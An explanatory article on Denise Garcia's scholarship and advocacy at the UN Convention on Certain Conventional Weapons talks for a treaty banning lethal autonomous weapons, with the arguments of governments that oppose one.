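# Denise Garcia's advocacy at the United Nations for a treaty on autonomous weapons

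## Garcia's part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Denise Garcia is a Brazilian political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston who has argued since 2014 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since May 2014, under a 1980 arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Garcia took part in the early meetings as a member of a delegation of campaigning scholars, and in April 2016 she addressed the diplomats as an invited expert.

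### Career and affiliations

Garcia studies how new international rules on weapons come about. According to *Denise Garcia*, a profile by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, she earned her first degree in Brasília in 1994 and her doctorate at the Graduate Institute in Geneva in 2006, and has worked at the UN and other international organisations. She joined Northeastern in 2006 after three years at Harvard. Her early books are about small arms and disarmament diplomacy. Much of her work concerns norms, the standards of conduct that states come to expect of one another whether or not a treaty spells them out.

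Garcia's earliest article on robotic weapons listed in Forum on the Arms Trade's profile, *Denise Garcia*, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2014, the month diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss these weapons. In it, she urged the United States to ban them. Her book *The AI Military Race* followed in 2023. According to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), she has also run a month-long programme for her students in Geneva every year since 2007. The programme is separate from the weapons talks.

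Garcia's link to the talks was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars founded in 2009. It is easily confused with the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which also speaks at the Geneva meetings. ICRAC co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) launched in 2013 to call for a ban. Garcia was a member of ICRAC by May 2014 and later became its vice-chair. The profiles that mention this post give no dates for it. A more recent profile by HCSS does not mention ICRAC, so she may have given up the post.

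From 2017 to 2022 she also sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an advisory body. The German foreign ministry funded it to assist the talks with research, and its members included engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). More recently Garcia has been a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. Northeastern Global News (2024) reported that she attended a summit on the subject in Seoul that September in this role. The summit, which brought together political leaders, academics and AI experts, was not part of the Geneva talks.

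### The weapons under discussion

UN documents call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2016), described them as systems that "can select and attack targets without human intervention". Garcia similarly defined them in *Killer Robots* (2015), written for *Ethics & International Affairs*, as systems that, "once programmed and activated, can choose targets without further human intervention". Under her definition, a person still programs and activates the weapon but does not choose its targets. Her definition therefore excludes a drone whose pilot chooses each target from a distance.

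The line is harder to draw for weapons already in service, some of which leave people little to do once they are running. Norway's delegation made this point in 2014, and the Red Cross urged governments to look at the growing autonomy of existing weapons instead of at science fiction. Most governments preferred to treat the subject as a future issue. At the end of the first meeting, most delegations thought it was too early to agree on a definition. In 2016, sixteen governments, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom, stated that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Garcia had written the same in 2015.

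Because there was no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, much of the debate shifted to the role of humans. Article 36, a British NGO, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 memo to the delegates, according to Gizmodo Australia. The idea is that people must keep real control over which targets a weapon strikes and over each attack. Most of the governments that spoke in 2014 stressed the importance of this control, but the Indian and American delegations hesitated.

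American officials preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The campaign wanted human control over every individual attack, while the American policy covered judgment across the whole development and use of a weapon, so people could exercise much of that judgment before the weapon went into action. In April 2016 the delegates settled on "appropriate human involvement", a compromise that did not resolve the disagreement.

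### The Convention and the Group

The Convention is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. States accept the protocols separately, so a party to the Convention is not automatically bound by all of them. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons most often cite Protocol IV, which outlawed blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had begun to use them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a sixth protocol. The Convention had 123 parties in 2016, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. By custom, the parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

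Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. Six months later, in November, the Convention's parties agreed to hold a Meeting of Experts, with a mandate only to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Two more meetings followed, in April 2015 and April 2016. The meetings were informal. The chair wrote up the discussion on his own responsibility, and no government had to endorse his account.

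The 2016 meeting produced one agreed text, which recommended that the parties consider setting up a Group of Governmental Experts at their Review Conference that December. They set one up, and it first met in November 2017. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, explained in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) why campaigners wanted a Group. It has formal status, which raises the expectation of a concrete result, and the UN translates its key documents into the official languages, which helps smaller delegations follow the talks. It would also stay open to NGOs and to states outside the Convention.

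### How outsiders take part

Only states make decisions at these meetings, but people from outside government can reach the diplomats in several ways. The easiest to arrange is a side event, a panel that an organisation holds in a UN conference room, usually over lunch. Delegates don't have to attend, and nothing said there enters the formal discussion.

NGOs can also make statements from the floor when the chair calls on them, usually after the governments. The speaker presents the organisation's position, which may differ from his or her own. A recent example is Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered to the Group on 1 September 2026.

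Invited experts had a more prominent role at the Meetings of Experts. The chair asked academics and other specialists to open each session with short presentations, and governments then asked questions or gave their own views. Invited experts addressed the full meeting, spoke only for themselves, and might well disagree with other panelists.

### May 2014: the side event and the missing women

The first Meeting of Experts ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. ICRAC sent eleven people as part of a campaign delegation of about forty. *Delegation of Campaign Members* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014), the list the coalition gave the UN beforehand, includes Garcia. Her public role was modest. The campaign announced her as moderator of the lunchtime side event on 14 May, "Technical and Operational Concerns" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014). The speakers were three of her ICRAC colleagues (the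 roboticist Noel Sharkey, the ethicist Heather Roff and the physicist Jürgen Altmann) and Maya Brehm of Article 36.

The event was well timed, since governments had finished their own session on the technology that morning. In that session, Sharkey had argued against Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who thought machines might one day behave better in war than soldiers do. More than 100 delegates attended each of the campaign's four side events that week, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014). As moderator, Garcia would have introduced speakers and taken questions, so we can learn little from the event about what she herself argued in Geneva that year.

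The chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, had lined up 18 expert presenters for the official programme, none of them women. Yet qualified women were available. Two female ambassadors, from Mali and Sierra Leone, ran legal sessions, Roff made a statement from the floor for ICRAC, and three of the five people on Garcia's lunchtime panel were women. Norway's delegation expressed disappointment at the lack of female experts in the opening debate, and so did Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines.

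On 14 May the women in the campaign's delegation met to discuss what to do. Article 36 started a pledge for men who would refuse invitations to all-male panels on disarmament, and more than fifty had signed by early 2015. The campaign and others also drew up lists of women whom organisers could invite. The campaign's list for the next meeting, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Suggested Women Experts* (2014), placed Garcia under "Policy", as a Brazilian scholar working on international law, security and new norms. Many of the roboticists on the list had never taken a public position on the weapons, and Elizabeth Quintana, a British military analyst also on it, had spoken against a ban.

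The share of women then rose. They gave a third of the 30 presentations in 2015, and 12 of the 34 invited speakers in 2016 were women, including Garcia. The campaign had given the organisers an updated binder of names before the 2016 meeting. Its lobbying very probably helped, but there is no direct evidence that it got Garcia her invitation.

She was also due to attend the 2015 meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation List* (2015), which the coalition finalised two weeks beforehand, includes her in ICRAC's delegation but without a speaking role.

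### April 2016: the security panel

Garcia's main appearance at the UN talks was on the afternoon of 14 April 2016, during the third Meeting of Experts, in a session on whether autonomous weapons might destabilise a region or the world. She warned that the weapons would spread, loosen restraint on the use of force and undermine the norms that protect civilians. Ambassador Yvette Stevens of Sierra Leone chaired the session, and Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the week. The programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three other speakers. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat and former head of UN disarmament affairs, came from the Pugwash Conferences, an association of scientists concerned with war. Vadim Kozyulin came from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, and Eneken Tikk-Ringas from the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

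The panel was mostly sympathetic. Dhanapala argued from history that prohibitions can prevent arms races, and Kozyulin also warned of an arms race. The exception was Tikk-Ringas, who looked at the military advantages states might expect from the weapons and at the role of advanced technology in deterrence.

Wareham recorded only two governments taking the floor after Garcia's presentation. China's delegation asked a question, and Pakistan's asked whether the Convention was giving security enough attention and whether other UN bodies might help. In contrast, 22 states had spoken in the legal session the previous morning, and 15 in the ethics session just before Garcia's. Possible reasons include fatigue on the fourth day and the fact that many military lawyers had come to talk about law. Still, nothing in the exchange suggests that her presentation changed any government's position.

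UNODA listed Garcia under her department at Northeastern, without mentioning ICRAC. Wareham counted her among five campaign members who addressed the meeting "in their expert capacity", alongside Roff and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, also of ICRAC. Both descriptions are accurate, because Garcia belonged to the campaign but spoke for herself. ICRAC gave its own position in a separate statement from the floor during the same session.

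WGBH's profile says she "testified to the United Nations" in 2016, presumably referring to this panel. "Testified" slightly overstates it, because she gave an invited talk, one of 34 that week, at an informal meeting of the Convention's parties. The talk did not have the standing of evidence before a UN court or inquiry.

### After 2016

All of these appearances came before the Group existed. ICRAC's online archive, *Statements*, includes none read out by Garcia among its entries from April 2018 to May 2025. Sharkey and the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta spoke for the organisation at the Group's session in April 2018. Sharkey returned that August with Elke Schwarz, a political theorist. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, read the statement of March 2019. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the talks moved briefly to New York in May 2025 for consultations that the UN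 General Assembly had ordered the previous December. Asaro spoke there for ICRAC on ethics, and Matthew Breay Bolton spoke on security, which Garcia had covered nine years before.

No other record found so far shows Garcia addressing the Group, and her colleagues' statements to it can't be credited to her. But the records are too incomplete to show that she never spoke there. ICRAC's archive has no statement to the Group between March 2019 and May 2025, and other lists of speakers often leave out personal names. For example, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) identifies most speakers only by their delegation. Garcia may also have contributed through iPRAW, which held its own events alongside the Group's sessions while she was a member, though Ian McLeod presented the panel's latest report at one of these events in April 2018.

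## Her case for a binding treaty

Garcia argues that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, leave nobody answerable for unlawful killings, and let machines make a decision that only people should make. She thinks current law is too unclear to prevent these harms, so governments should agree on a treaty before the weapons spread. She has made most of this case in print, while her 2016 talk to diplomats in Geneva was mainly about security.

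### The 2016 presentation

In her presentation to the security panel, which the UN posted online and Wareham summarised, Garcia warned about proliferation and the use of force. She also argued that the weapons would jeopardise the norms behind "humanitarian disarmament", the practice of banning or restricting weapons such as landmines because of the harm they do to people.

Kozyulin, who spoke just before Garcia, listed operational dangers that were mostly technical, such as jamming, hacking, lost communications and design faults. Garcia was concerned about norms as well as the machines. Wareham does not record her asking for a particular treaty, or discussing responsibility or dignity. The meeting had already spent a day on law and a morning on ethics.

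The next day, governments agreed on a list of topics for the future Group. The list included arms races, the threshold for armed conflict, and proliferation, including to armed groups. Garcia had raised similar points, as had others. Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli legal scholar, had warned that morning that the weapons might lower the threshold for war, and John Borrie of the UN's disarmament research institute spoke about arms races on the Friday.

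Garcia explained her reasoning at greater length in *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (Garcia, 2016), an article for the *European Journal of International Security*. She had presented early versions to academic audiences in 2013, before the Geneva talks began, and had published a blog post of the same title two months before her UN talk. The talk and the article probably overlapped a good deal, but the talk can't have included everything in the article, which also covers armed drones and cyberattacks.

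### Arms races and the threshold for war

Garcia's security argument begins with the spread of drones. In *The Case Against Killer Robots* (Garcia, 2014), she cited American government figures showing that 76 countries had some kind of drone in 2012 and that 16 had armed ones. She thought commercial interests had driven this spread more than any strategic assessment of the risks. Some countries had also built forerunners of autonomous weapons. South Korea's guard robots on the border with North Korea had human operators, but in automatic mode they could detect body heat and fire a machine gun without an operator.

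She expected autonomous weapons to spread in the same way. She wrote in her 2015 essay for Ethics & International Affairs that even if careful governments built weapons that complied with the law, less scrupulous buyers would get them too. How fast the weapons would spread depends partly on cost. At the 2016 meeting, Collin Koh, a Singaporean security analyst, thought autonomous naval weapons were too expensive for most nations. Garcia was thinking more of software and small machines, whose components are widely available and also have civilian uses.

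Garcia also argues that autonomous weapons could make governments quicker to go to war. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers may die, so a government that can send machines instead has less to lose and may turn to force sooner. She made this argument in her 2014 article, in a passage quoted in Afflictor's blog post *Wars Fought By Killer Robots Are No Longer Hypothetical*. She developed it in 2016, arguing that drones, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons all allow warlike acts without the traditional costs.

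Drones were her main evidence. She argued that their convenience had encouraged the United States to kill suspects in countries where it was not at war, and that this was part of a wider move from diplomacy to force. She did not think that drones were inherently illegal. Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger, so they are better evidence about remote weapons than about autonomous ones. On her account, autonomy would put people at a greater distance from the killing and make it harder to establish who was behind an attack. Both could make force more tempting, though any estimate of how much would be a guess.

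Garcia also worried about wars that nobody intended. Programs written in different countries might behave erratically when they interacted in battle, and hackers might turn a weapon against its owner. On the last day of the 2016 meeting, India's delegation raised the related concern of a high risk of escalation if evenly matched powers used such weapons against each other.

By 2021 the arms race had become her main theme. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had just urged the country to embrace competition in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Wars* (Garcia, 2021), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, she called this a return to the failed strategy of the Cold War. That rivalry had produced about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and their owners later dismantled all but 13,410. She thought the money for another race would be better spent on preventing pandemics and climate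 disasters. The comparison is good evidence that arms races can be wasteful, but weaker evidence that they lead to war, since the two nuclear superpowers avoided fighting each other directly.

### Who is responsible

Garcia asks who should answer for an attack by an autonomous weapon on a group of civilians whom no person chose as a target. In her 2016 article, she considered the manufacturer, the programmers, the commander who ordered the mission and the soldiers who launched the weapon, none of whom made the final decision. Citing Heyns's 2013 report, she wrote that this could create a "responsibility vacuum".

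Garcia's legal argument starts from the rule that a state is responsible for a wrongful act when the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, also depends on knowing who carried out an attack. If investigators can't trace a strike to anyone, nobody can enforce these rules. Garcia thought that people who don't expect to answer for an attack have less reason to hold back, so her argument about responsibility supports her argument about the threshold for war.

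Garcia returned to the problem while discussing her book in *Military AI*, a December 2023 interview with Northeastern Global News. She said the law has evolved around human beings, and it is hard to see who would be accountable once a robot or software is involved. She also expected war crimes to become harder to prosecute.

Garcia's argument is stronger on whether a court can convict a person for an attack than on the separate question of whether a government has to answer for it. A government generally answers for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a machine picked the target, if someone can show whose weapon it was. To convict someone of a war crime, a court usually has to establish what that person knew and intended. That is harder when a commander lawfully launched a weapon that then did something nobody expected.

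### Human dignity

Garcia's other moral objection concerns the decision to kill, regardless of what happens after an attack. In 2015 she wrote that engineers might one day program a weapon to follow all the relevant law, but that even this would not be good enough, because a decision to kill calls for moral judgment and robots cannot be programmed to have it. A year later she added that people can show compassion and interpret what they see. She granted that a machine's lack of passion might sometimes be useful.

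In the 2023 interview, Garcia put the point in terms of the victims: "When humans are reduced to data, then human dignity will dissipate." The weapon fires when its sensors match a person to a target profile, without anyone having considered whether that person should die. On this view, the victim is wronged even if he was a lawful target whom a human soldier would also have shot.

Greater accuracy would not answer Garcia's objection from dignity, though it might answer many of her others. In 2015, for example, she also warned that a robot might mistake a child pointing a toy for a kneeling soldier with a gun. Better sensors could reduce that risk, and if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers, the example would support using it. Dignity is therefore her best reason for a permanent ban, although she has written much less about it than about security.

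Garcia looked for legal support in the Martens Clause and human rights law. The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience where no specific treaty rule covers them. Garcia took this to mean that governments must consider the moral effects of a new weapon. Human rights law protects the right to life in peacetime as well as in war. She expected police forces to use autonomous weapons too, so a weapon that satisfied the law of armed conflict might still break other law.

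In the 2015 essay she went further and tied the decision to kill to *ius cogens*, the small set of norms that no state may set aside. Lawyers widely accept that the ban on arbitrary killing has something like this status, but that doesn't imply that a human being must make every decision to kill. Garcia did not show that states already recognise such a rule, and there would be less need for a treaty if they did.

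### Preventive security governance

Garcia argues for regulating autonomous weapons before their effects become clear. She calls this approach "preventive security governance", a term she defined in the 2016 article. It means writing down specific or new global norms, derived from existing international law, where rules are absent or imprecise, so that everyone knows what conduct to expect.

Garcia started from the premises that international security depends partly on regulating arms, since all states gain when dangerous weapons are controlled or prohibited, and that cooperation and openness about new weapons make the world safer. She then argued that existing law leaves too much uncertain about autonomous weapons. For example, the law of armed conflict obliges states to review new weapons, but she noted that only a handful do so regularly.

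Garcia took the idea of prevention from environmental policy, where it was more developed. She acknowledged that it had seldom worked for weapons. Most treaties follow evidence of harm, and it is difficult to campaign against a weapon that has no victims yet. She thought scientists could help make up for the missing evidence by explaining what a technology was likely to do. She relied heavily on a July 2015 open letter in which leading AI and robotics researchers opposed a military AI arms race. She also wanted to shift "the burden of military utility". She did not explain this, but she seems to have meant that governments wanting a weapon should have to show why they need it, instead of its opponents having to prove the harm.

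Near the beginning of the article, Garcia wrote that the new technologies had not yet opened a "gaping legal hole" and that existing law might be enough. By the end, she had decided that it was not enough for autonomous weapons because it was unclear. But governments can also clarify law through guidelines or a code of conduct. Garcia herself proposed a prohibition treaty only for autonomous weapons, and recommended common rules for drones and UN rules to prevent cyberattacks. Preventive governance therefore explains why governments should act early, but her case for a ban rests on her other arguments.

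*The AI Military Race* (2023) extends this approach into what Garcia calls "common good governance", in which governments and other bodies work together to produce benefits that everyone shares. Allison Pytlak, a former member of the campaign's steering committee, reviewed the book for *Global Policy* and listed the conditions that Garcia thinks such cooperation requires: authoritative knowledge, precautionary rules, communities of experts, advocacy networks that cross borders, and cooperation to create a sense of urgency. The campaign against autonomous weapons had met most of these conditions by 2023 but had not secured a treaty.

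According to Northeastern University's *Denise Garcia, Professor of Political Science and International Affairs*, the book draws on the bans on nuclear and chemical weapons, and on agreements covering nuclear testing, outer space, the ozone layer, the polar regions and the oceans. These agreements vary in how well they illustrate prevention. Governments banned chemical weapons after armies killed great numbers of people with them, and protected the ozone layer after scientists found the damage. The outer space agreement is closer to what Garcia has in mind, because states agreed in 1967, before anyone had stationed nuclear weapons in orbit, not to put them there.

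### The precedent of blinding lasers

The closest precedent is the Convention's own Protocol IV, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. It forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't forbid other military lasers, such as those that measure the distance to a target, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.

In her 2016 article, Garcia named expanding bullets, banned in 1899, and blinding lasers as the two weapons that governments had outlawed in advance. She dated the laser ban to 1998, when the protocol came into force. On the first day of the 2016 meeting, Costa Rica's delegation also cited the laser ban, saying that states should likewise prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone built them.

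According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, blinding lasers had considerable military value, and several countries had invested in developing them before governments banned them. This arguably makes the ban a more useful precedent for Garcia against sceptics who might expect governments to ban only weapons that nobody wants.

Governments also had similar concerns about the lasers. Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned against the weapons, recalled that governments worried about the Martens Clause, the danger to civilians, proliferation and unclear law, and wanted to protect legitimate uses of the technology. Garcia raises all of these points. She addressed legitimate uses in a later essay for Ethics & International Affairs, *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), arguing that a ban would not hold back civilian AI and that technology companies had made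 this clear themselves.

But the comparison has limits. Garcia explained both earlier bans by the injuries the weapons caused, which were worse than any military purpose required. An autonomous weapon may leave an ordinary bullet wound. Garcia objects to how it selects the victim. She recognised this difference in the 2016 article, where she wrote that a ban would have to prohibit delegating the authority to kill, whereas most earlier treaties had targeted particular categories of weapon. The laser protocol is therefore good evidence that governments can act early, but negotiators can't copy its text. It is also narrower than the ban on development and production that the campaign wants, since it covers only use and transfer.

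Garcia also feared that the world might soon pass "the tipping point for a preventive prohibition". In the 2017 essay, she mentioned three systems with some autonomy that were already in service or on sale: the British Brimstone anti-tank missile, Norway's Joint Strike Missile and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets.

### What she wants governments to prohibit

Garcia opposes weapons that make the decision to kill, but she has never asked for a ban on all military robots. In 2015 she listed reconnaissance, demining and disaster relief among their good uses, and accepted that robots would have a larger role in future wars. She has not always made the same distinction between acceptable and unacceptable robots.

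In 2014 she wanted the United States to take the lead on an international agreement that would ban killer robots and regulate other autonomous systems. This resembles what diplomats now call a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In the 2015 essay she put more weight on meaningful human control, which she explained through three requirements. The people planning an attack must have full information about the target area and the aims of the mission. A human must deliberately consider any lethal action. To remedy the responsibility vacuum, she also required that those who assess the information for each attack be accountable for it.

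The 2016 article is less clear about defensive weapons. Garcia noted that the AI researchers wanted to ban only offensive autonomous weapons, while ICRAC and the campaign wanted to ban defensive ones too. She called a preventive treaty the surest path for "lethal autonomous technologies" in general, but in her closing paragraph she endorsed the researchers' narrower demand. The distinction matters for a defensive system such as Iron Dome, which fires at rockets instead of people but can launch an interceptor without human intervention.

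Garcia stated her proposal most precisely in December 2017, when she said a treaty should prohibit any weapon system that eliminates "meaningful human control over the critical functions and the decisions to kill". The critical functions are selecting and attacking targets. Under this wording, a weapon's purpose matters less than whether people still control it. It remains unclear how much control is enough, particularly for a defensive system that has only seconds to react. She suggested that France might champion the treaty, and that states should negotiate it outside the Convention, in a forum that decides by majority.

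Garcia's later work covers more of the military uses of AI, and her proposals became broader too. In 2021 she again wanted the United States to lead, this time towards international rules that would prevent an AI arms race. Pytlak read the 2023 book as chiefly demanding a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons. In the interview about the book, Garcia herself called for policies, treaties and bans on specific technologies, along with agreed rules for military AI.

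Her work on the Global Commission might suggest a bigger change. Northeastern Global News' *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications* (2024) describes her part in the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which more than 60 countries endorsed, including the United States. Garcia said she played "a very active role" in shaping the draft. The blueprint calls for human control and respect for international law, but it isn't a treaty. The article describes the aim as keeping people "in the loop" rather than banning the technology outright.

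The reporter drew that contrast, though, and Garcia may not have put it that way. In the same article she complained that myths diplomats kept repeating in Geneva were "delaying the process of a new treaty". She evidently still wanted one, and probably saw the blueprint as a step towards it. A rule of human control can also be a ban, because a treaty that required a person to make every decision to kill would outlaw any weapon that made the decision itself.

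## The case against a new treaty, and her answers

The governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and that states can settle the details through weapons reviews and voluntary cooperation. Some add that the weapons could spare civilians. Few governments oppose a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots, put the number at about a dozen in a statement to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. She named the United States, Israel and Russia, all important producers of advanced weapons.

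### Where the main opponents stand

The United States argues that the law already requires human judgment where it matters most: in telling combatants from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions. It rejects adding a fixed standard of control. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the Lieber Institute's outside analysis of the American position, gives an example of why one standard might not fit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) used over a city. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in the Group and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

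By September the United States had accepted a compromise, joining the Group's consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument, including paragraphs on "control and human judgment". American diplomats praised those paragraphs at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). They wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply. But in November, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

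Russia opposes new restrictions most strongly. Its delegate told the September meeting that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for them and that autonomous weapons had big advantages. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. In the previous day's general debate, also in a United Nations (2026) transcript, Russia complained that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans.

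Israel has made the most careful legal argument. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it called existing law "a sufficient legal framework for any future use" of the weapons in armed conflict. It argued that no rule of international law requires "human control", and that control, predictability and reliability may help an army obey the rules but are not rules themselves. Israel also objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, because a weapon that would be unlawful in a crowded town might be lawful against warships on the open sea. At the September 2026 meeting, Israel's delegate stressed that the Group's report left the legal status of any instrument open, and did not repeat the 2024 arguments.

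India's current position is softer. It welcomed the elements and their "two-tier approach" and did not rule out an instrument, whereas Russia denied that new rules were needed at all. But India wanted the Group to continue deliberating, and it warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. It also pointed out that states face different security conditions.

### Does existing law already cover the problem?

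Legal experts already disagreed at the first Meeting of Experts in 2014 about whether existing law was adequate for autonomous weapons. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor and former official in the George W. Bush administration, told the Arms Control Association afterwards that many states recognised existing law as "a robust framework" for new weapons, even if autonomous ones posed some challenges. Heyns, the UN rapporteur, thought new legal concepts would be necessary.

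Garcia complains that the law on autonomous weapons is unclear, though nobody in this debate claims that they are outside it. The American delegation offered an answer to her worry about responsibility at the same 2014 meeting. According to Wareham, it argued that "Weapons systems don't make decisions". People set the criteria for an attack, and the machine compares what its sensors detect with those criteria. A commander who launches the weapon is then responsible for the criteria, much as a gunner is responsible for his aim. This argument is convincing for a weapon that homes in on a particular radar signal, but less so for software that has learned from data what a target looks like, because the commander may be unable to foresee what it will match.

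Opponents of a treaty rely heavily on weapons reviews to apply existing law to autonomous weapons. Before an army adopts a weapon, government lawyers examine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that could not be aimed at a military target would fail the review. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, also requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and sets the American standard on human judgment.

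Garcia answers that only a handful of states regularly carry out reviews. A software update may also change how a weapon selects targets after lawyers have approved it. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the Group chair's December draft, included wording on changes that significantly affect target selection. Ireland regretted that the final version left out reviews of modified systems, and the United States listed the subject among those needing more work. The draft also encouraged states to exchange their review practices, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are without access to them.

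Still, governments could review more weapons, and review them again after updates, without a treaty. The harder problem is that they disagree about what the law requires. Brazil complained in September that the Group's report failed to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Israel argued in 2024 that building prohibitions around predictability would be "problematic" because predictability is not itself a rule of humanitarian law. So two governments that both appeal to existing law could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

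This supports Garcia's view that the law is unclear. The best reply is that lawyers also disagree about rules that have been in treaties for decades, such as the rule against excessive civilian harm, and that a new treaty would add more wording for them to dispute. The United States proposes explaining in more detail how the existing rules apply.

But some of what campaigners want goes beyond explaining existing law. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the draft prohibitions for largely repeating that law. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026) called additional prohibitions and restrictions "indispensable". The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones. Existing law evidently doesn't prohibit every weapon that targets people, since soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers,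 so whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people is a choice about what the law should be.

Delegates at the Review Conference in November argued over this point. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), one draft suggested that an instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Løvold, who supports a treaty, blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the text.

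Several governments could test whether the law is clear enough by separately reviewing the same weapon and publishing their conclusions. If their lawyers largely agreed on where and how an army could use it, Garcia's argument that new rules are needed for clarity would be much weaker. If they kept disagreeing, guidance alone would probably not be enough. The test would not settle whether machines should be allowed to target people.

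### Voluntary norms instead of a treaty

Governments that reject binding rules may still accept common standards. The United States proposed in September that states voluntarily share how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, arguing that this would build confidence and help the Group keep up with the technology. India wanted a forum for comparing how states implement the new elements and the eleven guiding principles that the Group adopted in 2019.

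Governments can agree on voluntary standards faster than on a treaty, revise them as the technology changes, and include states that would never join a treaty. Garcia has worked on such standards, most recently the Seoul blueprint, but she wants a treaty as well.

The disadvantage is that a government can abandon its own policy when that policy becomes inconvenient. Austria also warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The Lieber Institute describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic that shows how much may depend on national policy. The Pentagon resisted contractual limits on using the company's AI in fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control, but such an agreement offers foreign governments little protection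 if the policy changes.

States can adopt both a treaty and voluntary standards. Norway and Switzerland want binding rules but are open to combining them with non-binding guidelines. Voluntary standards are therefore a weak reason to oppose a treaty, unless governments use them to put off negotiating one.

### Would autonomy spare civilians?

Ronald Arkin made the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in his debate with Sharkey at the 2014 meeting. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* assumes that people will go on fighting wars, and argues that engineers should therefore try to make those wars less cruel. He told the diplomats that the human being was "the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A frightened soldier may shoot too soon, but a machine can wait because it has no life to protect.

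Arkin told *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that such machines could reduce civilian casualties "if these systems are properly designed". In an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, summarised in Georgia Tech's *It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations* (2014), he said they would have to comply with humanitarian law and outperform humans. "If that bar cannot be met then they should not be deployed," he said (quoted in Giles, 2014). He supported a moratorium until the machines met that standard, but thought an outright ban premature and perhaps unenforceable.

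Some governments have since taken up the humanitarian argument without Arkin's moratorium. American diplomats argued in a statement to the Group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), that taking advantage of the technology's benefits could be as important as minimising its risks. Israel and Russia also claim humanitarian benefits. These arguments concern what well-designed weapons could do, and none of the three statements gave evidence from combat.

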